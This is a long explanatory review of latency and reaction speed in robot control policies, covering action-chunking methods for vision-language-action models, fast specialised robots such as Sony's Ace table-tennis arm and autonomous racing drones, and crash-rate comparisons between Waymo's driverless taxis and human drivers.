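Consecutive chunks can also conflict. Many policies start each prediction from random noise, so one chunk may steer the hospital robot left of a trolley and the next may steer it right, even if nothing has changed. Switching from one chunk to the next halfway makes the robot swerve, and averaging the two steers it into the trolley.

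### Joining the new chunk to the old one

*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, by Kevin Black, Manuel Galliker and Sergey Levine, deals mainly with this disagreement. Its method, real-time chunking, produces the new chunk the way software repairs a damaged picture, keeping the intact part and filling in the rest to match.

The method works with policies that turn noise into actions in several small steps. With n steps, each one computes

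A(τ + 1/n) = A(τ) + (1/n) · v(A(τ), o, τ)

where A is the chunk, o is the observation, τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished actions), and v is a direction that the network has learned. At every step, real-time chunking adds a correction to v that pulls the new actions towards the old ones.

The strength of the pull depends on an action's position in the chunk. Suppose each chunk has 50 actions, and the robot has executed 25 from the old chunk and will execute six more before the new one is ready. The pull is at full strength for those six, because the robot will execute them anyway. It fades over the next 19, and there is no pull on the last 25 actions of the new chunk.

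Black and Levine work partly for Physical Intelligence, the company that develops π0.5, and Galliker works wholly for it. They tested the method with that model on a two-armed robot, which had to light a candle with a match, plug in a network cable, make a bed, fold laundry and put dishes in a sink. The tests took 480 attempts and 28 hours of robot time. In some attempts, the researchers added an artificial delay of 0.1 or 0.2 seconds. The added delay did not slow the robot down with real-time chunking, but with synchronous inference the robot became steadily slower as the delay increased. Two versions that averaged overlapping chunks made the arms shake so badly under the added delay that they triggered the robot's protective stop.

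Even after Black and colleagues subtracted the pauses from the synchronous times, the robot finished sooner with real-time chunking, which suggests that smoother movements led to fewer mistakes. But the bedding and dishes in these tests stay still while the robot computes its next plan. Real-time chunking pulls the new plan towards the old one, which could delay a swerve if a child ran into the robot's path. The best evidence against this worry comes from 12 simulated tasks, such as throwing, catching and balancing, where real-time chunking coped with delay better than the alternatives. Its success rate also kept rising as the robot replaced its chunks more often, which removes one reason for executing long chunks.

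The corrections raised π0.5's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds in these tests. A follow-up, *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025), avoids this by giving the network the committed actions during training, so that it learns to continue them. The robot performed as well and as fast as with the original method, and in simulation the new version did better at long delays. However, its developers have to guess what delays the robot will meet, and the network continues only the committed actions, whereas the original method also pulled later actions toward the previous plan, with gradually decreasing strength.

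A network that receives its own recent actions may also learn to copy them. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), a report by the electronics company Xiaomi on its VLA, describes this problem. When a robot trained in the usual way accidentally grabbed several layers of a towel, it kept repeating the same flinging motion, which could not flatten the towel. Xiaomi changed the network so that only the actions immediately after the committed ones could use them. Later actions had to depend on the camera images and the instruction.

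With this change, the robot folded 1.2 towels a minute instead of about 1.0. Each version worked for an hour in total, so the gain is roughly 12 towels. In a second task, taking apart Lego models, the two synchronous policies succeeded slightly more often than the asynchronous ones, which Xiaomi attributes to asynchronous robots being less reactive. Xiaomi's robot worked faster overall, but Xiaomi was measuring its own product, and neither task has an object that moves by itself.

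### Planning from where the robot will be

VLASH, a method by Tang and colleagues, gives the network the current image together with the robot's estimated state when the new chunk will begin. The robot can calculate this state from the actions it will execute before then. If its joints are now in state s and it will execute actions a₁ and a₂ before the new chunk is ready, the chunk will begin from about s + a₁ + a₂.

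The network first has to learn to use the robot's own state. Tang and colleagues found that existing vision-language-action models (VLAs) rely heavily on the image and make little use of this state. In training, they therefore paired each image with the robot states and matching actions from several slightly later moments. Because the same image now had several correct actions, the network had to use the state to choose the right one.

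VLASH's best-known figure, a reaction up to 11.8 times faster, is the ratio of the worst-case reaction times given earlier for π0.5 on an H100, 546 and 46 milliseconds. Both times were calculated from measured inference latency rather than timed on a robot, so they leave out delays from the camera and motors. Little of the speedup comes from using the future state, since almost any method that runs the model continuously avoids waiting for a long chunk to end. Real-time chunking, the closest rival in that comparison, would take 97 milliseconds if run continuously, about twice as long as VLASH.

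The future state matters more for accuracy. In the simulated throwing and catching tasks, with a delay of four control steps, VLASH succeeded in 81.7 per cent of attempts, compared with 51.2 per cent for simply switching to each new chunk when it arrived.

Tang and colleagues also used π0.5 to control a robot arm playing table tennis against a person. The model ran on a laptop with a powerful graphics processor. They merged each pair of actions into one, so the arm moved about twice as fast. The robot returned 11 of 20 serves with VLASH and none with synchronous inference. Robots built only for table tennis play far better. In a game where the robot had to strike targets as they lit up, its average score rose from 3.2 to 28.8 with VLASH.

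VLASH calculates where the robot will be, but not where the ball will be. Training may still teach the network some anticipation, because the later actions in a demonstration were right for the ball's later position, but the method does not give the network the ball's speed. If a child changes direction while the hospital robot's network is computing, the resulting plan will start from an accurate estimate of the robot's position but will still be based on the child's earlier position.

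### Discarding outdated actions

*DynamicVLA* (Xie, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combines a small model with strict timekeeping. The model has 0.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while many VLAs have several billion. It takes 0.226 seconds to produce a chunk of 20 actions, each lasting 0.04 seconds.

The model runs continuously. When a chunk of actions arrives, the robot discards the first six or so, whose time has passed, and starts with the next one. The remaining actions have to last until the next chunk arrives, so a chunk must be at least twice as long as the delay. Otherwise, the robot runs out of actions and waits.

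Xie and colleagues also built a benchmark called DOM (Dynamic Object Manipulation), in which a simulated arm has to pick up and place objects moving at up to 1 metre per second. The objects keep moving while the model computes. People operating a robot by remote control react too slowly to demonstrate such tasks reliably, so a program given each object's exact position and speed produced 200,000 demonstrations.

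After training on this data, DynamicVLA completed 47.1 per cent of 1,800 attempts. π0.5 completed 11.1 per cent, real-time chunking 11.2 and VLASH 12.3. The best of the other policies reached 13.6.

This is a very large lead, but Xie and colleagues built both the model and the benchmark. Although they fine-tuned the rivals on the same data, they had designed DynamicVLA for these tasks and spent ten days training it on them with 32 data-centre processors. They also tested versions of DynamicVLA with one feature changed or removed, which makes it easier to see where the lead comes from.

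| Version of DynamicVLA | Success on DOM |
|---|---|
| Complete | 47.1% |
| Executes outdated actions too | 39.7% |
| Waits between chunks | 36.1% |
| Waits and executes outdated actions | 30.3% |
| Receives only the latest image | 38.2% |
| Uses a slower image encoder (0.523 s per chunk) | 28.9% |

Better timing adds about 17 points. But the version that waits and executes outdated actions still does more than twice as well as the best rival, so about half the lead must come from something else, such as the training or the model's design.

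Seeing motion also helps. DynamicVLA normally receives the current image and one from 0.08 seconds earlier, and it loses 9 points without the earlier image. In Honda and colleagues' conveyor tests, where fast models had no advantage because the simulator was paused, it lost almost 40 points.

The tests also show that smooth movement alone helps little when objects move. Xie and colleagues tested three ways of joining DynamicVLA's overlapping chunks without discarding the outdated actions. Plain switching and averaging both scored 39.7 per cent, and a version of real-time chunking scored 39.8.

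Better timing was not enough to make a slow model perform well either. When Xie and colleagues added continuous computing and discarding to π0.5, its score rose only from 11.1 to 15.9 per cent, while the score of SmolVLA, a much smaller model, rose from 12.7 to 25.6 per cent.

Even the complete DynamicVLA did worst in the conditions most like the corridor. It completed 60.5 per cent of attempts when reacting to objects at different speeds, 38.5 per cent when objects abruptly changed motion, and 26.5 per cent when the simulator pushed or knocked objects. In tests on real arms, a second robot launched balls, cans and bottles at 0.3 to 0.7 metres per second. Xie and colleagues report that DynamicVLA was much better than π0.5, SmolVLA and VLASH at recognising and placing the right object. Instructions that depended on motion, such as picking up the slower of two balls, remained difficult.

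### Refreshing one action at a time

With all these methods, the network still has to finish a whole chunk before the robot can use any of it. *RAVEL* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) removes part of this wait by keeping a queue of future actions, in which the next action is almost finished and the last is pure noise. At every control step, the network removes a little noise from all of them, sends the first to the motors and adds a new noisy one at the end. Each action still goes through many refinement steps, but only one comes after the latest update.

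The slow part of the model, which interprets the image and instruction, runs separately from the fast part. The fast part uses the latest interpretation available, and RAVEL gives it the age of that interpretation. A small additional network can pass the current image directly to the fast part.

On one graphics card, this let π0.5 have its first action ready 93 milliseconds after receiving an image, instead of 273. Chen and colleagues then compared several methods on a real arm returning table-tennis balls and picking up cubes from a moving conveyor. They also recorded how old the image used to choose each action was when the robot sent that action to the motors. The table shows their results alongside those from the table-tennis test by Tang and colleagues.

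| Method | Balls returned (Tang and colleagues) | Balls returned (Chen and colleagues) | Cubes picked up (Chen and colleagues) | Median image age (Chen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 309 ms |
| Plain switching | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 236 ms |
| Real-time chunking | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 465 ms |
| VLASH | 11 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 244 ms |
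| RAVEL | not tested | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 118 ms |

VLASH picked up 18 cubes from the conveyor while plain switching picked up 4, although both worked from images of about the same age. VLASH's advantage must therefore come from using those images better. In table tennis, halving the age of the images seems to have mattered more, since RAVEL, which did this, returned three times as many balls as VLASH.

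Real-time chunking did badly in both laboratories, but neither had developed the method. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, it acted on images nearly half a second old, whereas Black and colleagues, who developed it, measured a total delay of only about 0.12 seconds on their own equipment. It may therefore have done badly in Chen and colleagues' tests simply because it ran slowly there. Smaller differences between methods are also uncertain, because each method had only 20 attempts. For example, 11 returns in 20 attempts gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 34 to 74 per cent.

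Faster reactions did not make the robot better at grasping. In a separate test of picking up a tennis ball and putting it in a basket, RAVEL succeeded in 45 per cent of attempts and the other methods in 40 to 45 per cent, though RAVEL's movements were smoother.

Chen and colleagues also ran DOM on their own computers, where the complete DynamicVLA scored 35.5 per cent, about 12 points below the 47.1 its developers reported. Both teams ran 1,800 attempts, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but differences in hardware and software can easily affect a test that depends on timing. The same model scored 26.1 per cent when it simply waited between chunks, and below 24 per cent with VLASH and with FASTER, the method of Lu and colleagues. RAVEL reached 46.9 per cent, clearly better than Chen and colleagues' result for DynamicVLA but no better than the published one.

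In one experiment, the researchers paused the simulator and varied the age of the images directly. The success rate fell from 46.9 per cent with images 0.08 seconds old to 31.1 per cent with images 0.32 seconds old. This is hard to reconcile with a result from Xie and colleagues, who added 0.08 and then 0.16 seconds of delay to DynamicVLA and reported a score of 47.06 per cent both times.

Giving the network the age of its information had an even larger effect. When Chen and colleagues labelled each new interpretation as current, ignoring the time spent computing it, the success rate dropped from 44.9 to 16.7 per cent. A robot can apparently learn to allow for a delay if it receives the length of that delay as input, at least when objects move in fairly regular ways.

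### Pairing a slow model with a fast one

RAVEL's division of labour resembles an older idea, in which some developers split the policy into a large model that interprets the scene a few times a second and a small one that controls the robot's movements. They often call these System 2 and System 1, after the psychologists' terms for slow, deliberate thinking and fast, automatic thinking. Nvidia's GR00T N1, a VLA for humanoid robots, uses this design. It resembles the layered architectures of the 1990s, but both layers are now trained networks.

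*Acting While Understanding* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such a split by dividing an existing VLA, UniVLA, at the point where it has interpreted the image and instruction but has not yet chosen any actions. The first part updates its interpretation in the background. The second part reuses the latest interpretation, combining it with the robot's current joint positions and recent movements to compute new actions.

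On a data-centre processor, the undivided model could produce 3.4 chunks per second, and the fast part alone could produce 35.6. The fast part of π0.5 reached 19.7. These rates are the server's capacity, while the robots received commands 20 times a second.

On real robots, the divided model completed 56 of 60 attempts at six tasks, such as stacking cubes and opening a drawer, while the undivided model completed 47. On one of the two robots, the average time per task fell from 17.4 to 13.1 seconds. A different method with an even faster action component completed only 24 of the 60 attempts, so speed alone does not explain the result.

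But the fast part of this system receives no new images. It can detect within a fraction of a second that the arm is not where it should be, but only the slow part can detect that someone has moved the cup. If the slow part takes about as long to interpret an image as the undivided model needed for a whole chunk, the robot processes a new image only about three times a second, however often it computes new actions.

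RAVEL's additional network is meant to close this gap. It raised the overall DOM score by only 3 points, but it raised success from 49.0 to 62.5 per cent in the tests of reacting to different speeds. Even crude information about the current scene seems to help when success depends on timing.

### Model size and faster chips

A larger model usually takes longer to run but may interpret its input better. Xie and colleagues tested this trade-off by varying how many layers they kept from DynamicVLA's language model.

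| Layers kept | Parameters | Time per chunk | Success on DOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 303 million | 0.127 s | 44.2% |
| 16 | 430 million | 0.226 s | 47.1% |
| 24 | 558 million | 0.317 s | 48.4% |
| 32 | 685 million | 0.373 s | 42.1% |

The 8-layer model was the fastest but did slightly worse than the next two fastest. The 32-layer model did worst, but delay alone probably doesn't explain this, since the 16-layer model had kept its full score at a total delay of about 0.39 seconds. The 32-layer model may have needed more training. All four models are tiny by current standards, so the table is weak evidence about models ten times the size.

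DOM's instructions are fairly simple, and a small model may lose abilities that the benchmark hardly tests. The hospital robot could react quickly to a moving shape without recognising that the shape is a child, or that the adult behind her is about to call her back. Tang and colleagues give this as a reason for speeding up large models instead of replacing them. Xiaomi's 4.7-billion-parameter model suggests this is possible. By the company's measurements, it answers questions about images nearly as well as the general vision-language model it is based on, and computes a chunk in 80 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card. That is about a third of the time Xie and colleagues report for DynamicVLA, which has less than a tenth of the parameters.

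Such comparisons are unreliable, however, because latency depends heavily on the processor, the software and the number of cameras. Chen and colleagues measured 273 milliseconds for π0.5 on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. Tang and colleagues measured 32 milliseconds for the same model on the same type of card, but they had optimised the software thoroughly and used only one camera image.

Many people expect, with some reason, that faster chips will solve the problem. π0.5 running continuously on that graphics card already has a calculated worst-case reaction time of 65 milliseconds, much shorter than a person's. More powerful processors would let larger models run at this speed.

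But a faster chip helps little if the robot still finishes long chunks of actions before it looks again. With half-second chunks and synchronous inference, moving π0.5 from the RTX 4090 to an H100 cuts the worst-case reaction time from 565 to 546 milliseconds. At 1.5 metres per second, that shortens the distance the hospital robot travels before reacting by less than 3 centimetres, compared with 75 centimetres if it keeps the RTX 4090 and runs the model continuously.

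Developers may also use the extra computing power to run larger models. Black and colleagues expect the processors that robots can carry to improve, but they also expect the best VLAs to grow as robot datasets grow. Until those processors can run the models fast enough, a mobile robot may have to send its images to a computer elsewhere. The developers of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, listed a network delay of 13 milliseconds over a wired connection in perfect conditions. A robot driving round a hospital has to use a wireless connection, and it needs a way to stop safely when that connection drops.

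## Robots that compete with experts in fast sports

A robot arm running π0.5 can return some of a person's table-tennis serves. An arm built only for table tennis now beats ranked professionals under official rules, and a racing drone has beaten champion pilots on a track where it reached 100 kilometres an hour. Robots can therefore be quick enough to deal with fast motion. But each of these machines handles one sport, in a space its developers prepared for or knew well, and it isn't clear how much of its skill would carry over to a hospital corridor.

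### The table-tennis robot Ace

Ace is a table tennis robot arm with eight joints, built by Sony AI. Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues described it in *Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot* (Nature, April 2026). According to Sony AI's *Ace Research Project*, nine cameras take 200 images a second, and software combines their views to calculate the ball's position. Three event cameras measure the ball's spin, which affects its flight and bounce and can exceed 9,000 revolutions per minute. The system needs 10.2 milliseconds to perceive the ball, and the arm receives new commands 1,000 times a second.

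Ace learned its rally strokes by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and a program scores the results. It practised in a simulator, on situations taken from recorded human play. In a match, one part of the system chooses what kind of shot to play, and the trained network carries it out.

In April 2025 Ace played five elite players and won three of the five matches. These players had over ten years' experience and trained about 20 hours a week (Walia, 2026, *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players*). According to Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players*, Ace lost to both professionals it faced that month, winning one game against them, and in December it won one of two matches against professionals.

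Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) lists its results against eight more professionals between February and April 2026:

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Matches Ace won |
|---|---|---|
| Hirano | 5 (women) | 100% |
| Kihara | 13 (women) | 100% |
| Shiomi | 32 (women) | 75%, then 100% three weeks later |
| Nagao | 195 (women) | 100% |
| Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | 33% |
| Okano | 179 (men) | 100% |
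| Igarashi | 211 (men) | 50% |
| Ono | 296 (men) | 0% |

The figures come from the company itself, and each percentage is based on only a handful of matches. Five of the nine sessions had no external umpire. All eight players were new to Ace, so they had little chance to find its weaknesses. Miu Hirano, who has two Olympic silver medals, said she could not guess what it was thinking the way she would with a human opponent. She thought it might rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men, and even if that is too high, very few people could beat it.

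Ace can also deal with sudden changes. The publisher's summary from Nature Asia mentions its quick reactions to balls that bounce off the net, when the arm has to alter a stroke it has already begun. By contrast, π0.5 failed almost every time the direction of motion changed abruptly in the DOMINO simulations.

### One return, from detection to stroke

Most table-tennis robots have relied on cameras around the court or on motion capture. *SMASH* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the cameras on the robot, a humanoid. The paper describes every step of a return, so we can see how long each step takes. The ball might take 0.6 seconds to travel 3.6 metres from the opponent's racket to the robot's.

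1. A stereo camera on the robot's head takes a pair of images every 17 milliseconds. A neural network finds the ball roughly in both, and a colour filter then finds its centre. The difference between the two views gives its distance.
2. A second camera, tilted down, reads seven printed markers on the table 120 times a second. From these, the software calculates where the robot is, and so where the ball is relative to the table.
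3. A Kalman filter estimates the ball's position and velocity, six numbers in all.
4. The software predicts when and where the ball will come within reach. It also works out how the racket must move to send the ball to the middle of the opponent's side.
5. The policy receives this target and the most suitable stroke from a library, and moves the whole body.

The filter and the forecast both use the same formula for the ball's acceleration:

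a = −k‖v‖v + g

where v is its velocity, k describes air resistance and g is gravity, pointing down. When the ball hits the table, the software reverses its vertical speed and reduces it by a fixed proportion.

The first forecast is poor. If each measured position is off by about 1 centimetre, a speed calculated from two images can put the predicted strike point wrong by almost half a metre. After ten images the error is down to 3 or 4 centimetres, but those images take 0.15 seconds to collect. (The real filter starts from a typical ball speed, so its early forecasts are better than this.)

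The robot can't wait that long, because the strokes in its library last 0.54 seconds up to contact, nearly the whole flight of the ball. It has to start moving towards a rough target and correct itself on the way. Ren, Li and colleagues trained it for this by adding random errors to the target and making them smaller as contact approached.

They tested the robot with 20 balls for each kind of sensing. With motion capture, it hit all 20 and returned 18 to the other side. With its own cameras, it hit 19 and returned 12. A difference in returns this large would occur by chance about one time in fifteen. The racket got almost equally close to its target either way, but its speed and angle were less accurate when the robot used its own cameras. Onboard sensing seems to have made the robot less precise but hardly affected whether it reached the ball in time.

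Ace often has much less time. At 20 metres per second, a ball would cover the same 3.6 metres in 180 milliseconds if it didn't slow down, which is shorter than even the simplest human reaction. If Ace needs three images to measure the ball's speed, its budget looks roughly like this:

| Step | Time needed | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next image | up to 5 ms | 175 ms |
| Take two more images | 10 ms | 165 ms |
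| Calculate the ball's position from the last one | about 10 ms | 155 ms |
| Wait for the next motor command | up to 1 ms | 154 ms |

Ace has about six sevenths of the time left for moving its arm, so faster computing would gain it little. Much of its recent improvement came from stronger motors, a weight reduction of more than 4 kilograms, and training that rewarded the network for moving into position early, though Sony AI also cut the detection time to 8.5 milliseconds. In table-tennis tests by Chen and colleagues, π0.5 acted on images that were typically 118 milliseconds old even with the quickest method, which would leave it little time to move against a ball this fast.

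### Racing drones

In drone racing, pilots steer a drone through a series of gates while wearing goggles that show the view from its camera. In 2016, the top speed in a competition for autonomous drones was 0.6 metres per second, slower than walking pace. In 2022, the University of Zurich's Swift became the first autonomous drone to beat champion-level pilots, reaching about 22 metres per second, and its developers published the result in 2023. Swift carried a stereo camera and did its computing on board. However, its developers had used motion capture to train part of the system, and the races took place on an indoor track under controlled conditions.

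*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that flew without any motion capture. The team, from Delft University of Technology, raced it in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, where other people had designed the track and built the drones. Each drone had one camera and inertial sensors and had to fly two laps through 11 gates with openings 1.5 metres wide. The Delft drone reached 28 metres per second and knocked out three human world champions in a row.

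None of those three champions has a finishing time in the heat he lost, and the official results give no time for the drone in the final. Crashes probably decided some of these heats. Still, the drone was faster. It took 17.18 and 16.59 seconds in the heats it finished, while the best human time in the tournament was 19.14 seconds. But flying faster made the drone less reliable. The version that won the time trial for autonomous drones finished five of its seven flights, while a much slower version finished 38 of 43.

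Much of the drone's success comes from how it finds its way round the course. Bahnam and colleagues describe a flight plan that contains the positions of the gates, although Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* says that the drone had no preloaded map. Ninety times a second, the drone compares the gates in its camera image with those it should see from its estimated position, and corrects the estimate. Between images, it updates the estimate using its inertial sensors and a mathematical model of the drone. A small network turns the estimate into motor commands 500 times a second.

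This is very fast localisation, and it depends on the gates staying still. On one flight, interference ruined three quarters of the images, and the drone flew more than 25 metres without a usable one. It still passed through one gate before crashing into the next. It could fly without images because it was predicting its own movement through a space where nothing else moved.

On the same weekend, the team entered a race with four autonomous drones on the track at once. Its drone, which could beat world champions around a course, took off first and caught up with slower drones. These were not on its map and it had no way to detect them, so it flew into one.

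Nine months later, the same laboratory won the main multi-drone race at the championship's second season, according to the organisers' announcement on ITWeb, *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026). That suggests rapid progress, though the result alone can't show how often the drone had to avoid others, because a drone that stays in front meets few of them. Another team, TII Racing, set the fastest lap, and its drone then raced the human world champion, Minchan Kim, in a best-of-nine final. They were tied at four wins each when the drone clipped a gate in the last run and did not recover, DroneDJ (2026) reports. Kim won 5–4, so the best human pilots and the best drones are still closely matched.

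### What makes the speed possible

| | Ace | SMASH | MonoRace |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it has to track | One ball | One ball and its own position | Its own position |
| What its developers supplied | Physics of flight, bounce and racket contact | The same, plus markers on the table | Map of the gates and a model of the drone |
| Goal | Win the point | Return the ball to the middle of the table | Finish two laps as fast as possible |
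| Sensors | Nine ordinary and three event cameras | Two cameras on the robot | One camera and inertial sensors on the drone |
| Practice | Simulated shots based on real ones | Simulated strokes, most of them generated from 400 human ones | Simulated flights with randomly varied drones |

All three robots could practise in simulation far more often than on real equipment, and the practice was useful because a few equations describe a flying ball or drone quite well.

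Their policies can also be small. Ace's has about 4.5 million parameters, around a hundredth as many as even the small DynamicVLA. MonoRace's control network has three layers of 64 artificial neurons, or roughly 10,000 parameters, and runs on the drone's flight controller. These networks don't need to recognise a cup or follow an instruction. Other software has already reduced the camera images to a few quantities that the developers chose long before the match.

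In Endsley's terms, people did most of Ace's comprehension beforehand, so it doesn't have to work out that the ball matters and the umpire doesn't. Projection is easier too, because only air, gravity, the net and the table can change the ball's path once it has left the opponent's racket, whereas a child in a corridor can change direction at any moment.

### What carries over to a kitchen or a street

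Robots can directly use some of Ace's technology in any room, including its fast cameras, the filter that estimates speed, and the controller that keeps correcting the arm's movement. An arm with Ace's hardware could probably catch a cup rolling off a kitchen counter if its software had picked out the cup and had a suitable grasp ready.

In an ordinary kitchen, though, there may be fifty objects in view, some of them new to the robot, and somebody may reach across the counter. The robot's goal changes with each instruction. There are no cameras fixed to the walls or markers printed on the worktop. On a street, the robot also meets people who react to it. A failure in either place is far more serious than one in Ace's matches, where a misjudged ball loses a point and the opponent stands safely on the other side of a table.

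These results may mean that engineers have largely solved the problem of making robots fast, but not of making one robot handle many tasks. Ace and MonoRace are fast because engineers stripped their tasks of nearly everything that makes a kitchen hard for a robot. Each new task would need its own sensors, simulator and list of what matters. heise online's *Sony's table tennis robot beats top players* reports that Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, compares Ace with the chess computer Deep Blue. The comparison also fits Ace's narrowness, since Deep Blue could only play chess.

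The other reading is that robots will learn a wider range of skills through the same kind of training on a larger scale. Ace's history gives this some support. According to Sony AI, Ace improved mostly through retraining between losing to professionals in 2025 and beating them in 2026. The policy network roughly doubled in size, and a single network that could play nine kinds of shot replaced a set of separate networks. If one network can learn nine shots, perhaps a bigger one can learn hundreds of household skills by practising in simulated kitchens with simulated people.

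But nine ways of hitting the same ball are much more alike than nine different tasks. In SMASH, one policy learned both normal and crouching strokes, but smashes needed a separate policy. Ace's developers also needed shots from increasingly strong human players, because their equations predict how a ball moves after someone hits it but not where a professional will aim. Similarly, a simulator for a hospital corridor would need realistic children, and simulated pedestrians that follow fixed rules have so far been a poor substitute for real people. A network that handled more tasks would probably also have to be larger, and therefore slower unless computers became faster too.

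The first reading describes current robots better. It is a weaker guide to what training on a much larger scale would achieve, because no result in these sports has tested that.

An experiment could help decide between the two readings. Developers would train the same type of policy on 10, 100 and then 1,000 different fast tasks in simulation, and test each version on fast tasks that none of them had practised. The tests would use a real robot with its own cameras, in unprepared rooms with people moving freely. If success on the new tasks rose steadily with the number of practised ones, while reaction time stayed at about a tenth of a second, the second reading would look right. The first would look right if the robot mastered whatever it had practised but kept failing at everything else. If it improved with unfamiliar objects but stayed poor with people, the remaining problem would be predicting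 what people do. Repeating some of the tests with exact positions from motion capture, as Ren, Li and colleagues did, would show how many of the failures come from the cameras.

A much smaller test may come sooner, at the AI Grand Prix, a race for autonomous drones only. The final is planned for November 2026 in Ohio, and the organisers tell teams to expect obstacles and visual distractions. Racing fast without crashing would show that drones can keep their speed in more cluttered surroundings, although they would still have a course to follow and no bystanders to avoid.

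## Safety records of driverless cars and other deployed robots

Driverless taxis are the largest test so far of robots that have to track a changing world. Unlike a racing drone, which flies without bystanders, a taxi passes thousands of people a day and has to predict which of them will step into the road. By the end of June 2026, cars run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

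### Waymo's crashes and the human benchmark

Waymo publishes an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the distance its taxis have driven. The company starts with police-reported crashes in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most. The estimate counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. The second rate is the fair comparison because Waymo counts only its own cars.

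People often don't report crashes to the police, while Waymo has to report even minor ones to the federal government. Waymo therefore assumes that 32 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported and raises the figure for human drivers to match. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments. It counts its own crashes regardless of who was at fault.

On this basis, Waymo's cars had about 183 crashes in which someone was injured, 82 per cent fewer than the estimated 1,024 for human drivers. They had three crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95 per cent fewer than the estimated 58 for human drivers.

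| Injury crashes | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–100% |

The intervals include chance variation in Waymo's counts but no uncertainty in the human benchmark, so the real uncertainty is larger. The same calculation gives a reduction of 85 to 99 per cent for serious injuries.

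The rows for intersections, pedestrians and cyclists are the most relevant to situational awareness, because avoiding these crashes usually requires predicting what someone else will do. Avoiding a single-vehicle crash, such as hitting a pole, mostly requires paying attention and keeping to a sensible speed. In many front-to-rear crashes, someone drives into the back of a taxi, which the taxi can do little to prevent.

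Crash rates can't show how much of the improvement comes from better prediction, because human drivers also crash when they are drunk, texting or speeding, which Waymo's cars avoid. But a car that ignored the speed of moving objects, as π0.5 did at the conveyor belt, could hardly have driven 271 million miles through cities with only seven crashes that injured a pedestrian. Engineers can evidently overcome slow computation and the failure to use motion information, at least when they concentrate on driving.

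### An independent count

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) checked Waymo's record by a different method in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. They read the federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each crash. This avoids having to guess how many crashes human drivers don't report.

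By their count, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68 per cent lower (95 per cent interval 60 to 75) than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there.

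Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers have 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, far fewer than the 3.77 in Waymo's human benchmark. Correcting for unreported crashes would raise 1.49 to about 2.2. Much of the remaining difference probably arises because Teoh and colleagues used whole urban areas, including quiet suburbs, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the busy districts where its taxis mostly drive. Waymo's approach is fairer if those districts really are more dangerous for everybody. But even counting every injury in Waymo's own data, its rate of 0.67 is 55 per cent lower than 1.49, so the choice of benchmark affects the size of its advantage much more than whether it has one.

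The independent count is too small to confirm the results for pedestrians and cyclists, so the evidence for these groups still comes mainly from Waymo. The count includes one Waymo crash with a pedestrian, which is consistent with a rate anywhere from 97 per cent below the human rate to 69 per cent above it. It also includes three crashes with cyclists, which put Waymo's estimated rate slightly above the human one, with an even wider range of uncertainty.

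### The federal crash reports

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. At first, they had to report almost any physical contact. In June 2025, NHTSA raised the property damage threshold for reporting, bringing it closer to the level at which police expect human drivers to report a crash.

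Raw totals from these reports are therefore easy to misread. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports 797 Waymo crashes in six months, but Waymo estimates that 41 per cent of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects changed the speed of either vehicle by less than 1 mile per hour. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) says that reported Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025 as the fleet grew. Of the 186 reported there so far in 2026, more than 80 per cent caused no apparent injury, and 82 happened while the Waymo was standing still.

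Other companies' records are harder to judge because the regulator does not require them to report how far they drive, so their crash rates cannot be calculated. Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, had 141 crashes in the sample studied by Teoh and colleagues, and 50 of these were serious enough that someone might have called the police. Of those 50, 41 happened without a driver on board, nearly all of them in 2023, the year Cruise stopped its driverless service. Teoh and colleagues thought the Cruise car was or may have been the main cause in 22 per cent of these driverless crashes, compared with 16 per cent for Waymo. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had 53 crashes up to the end of 2024, including ten serious enough that someone might have called the police.

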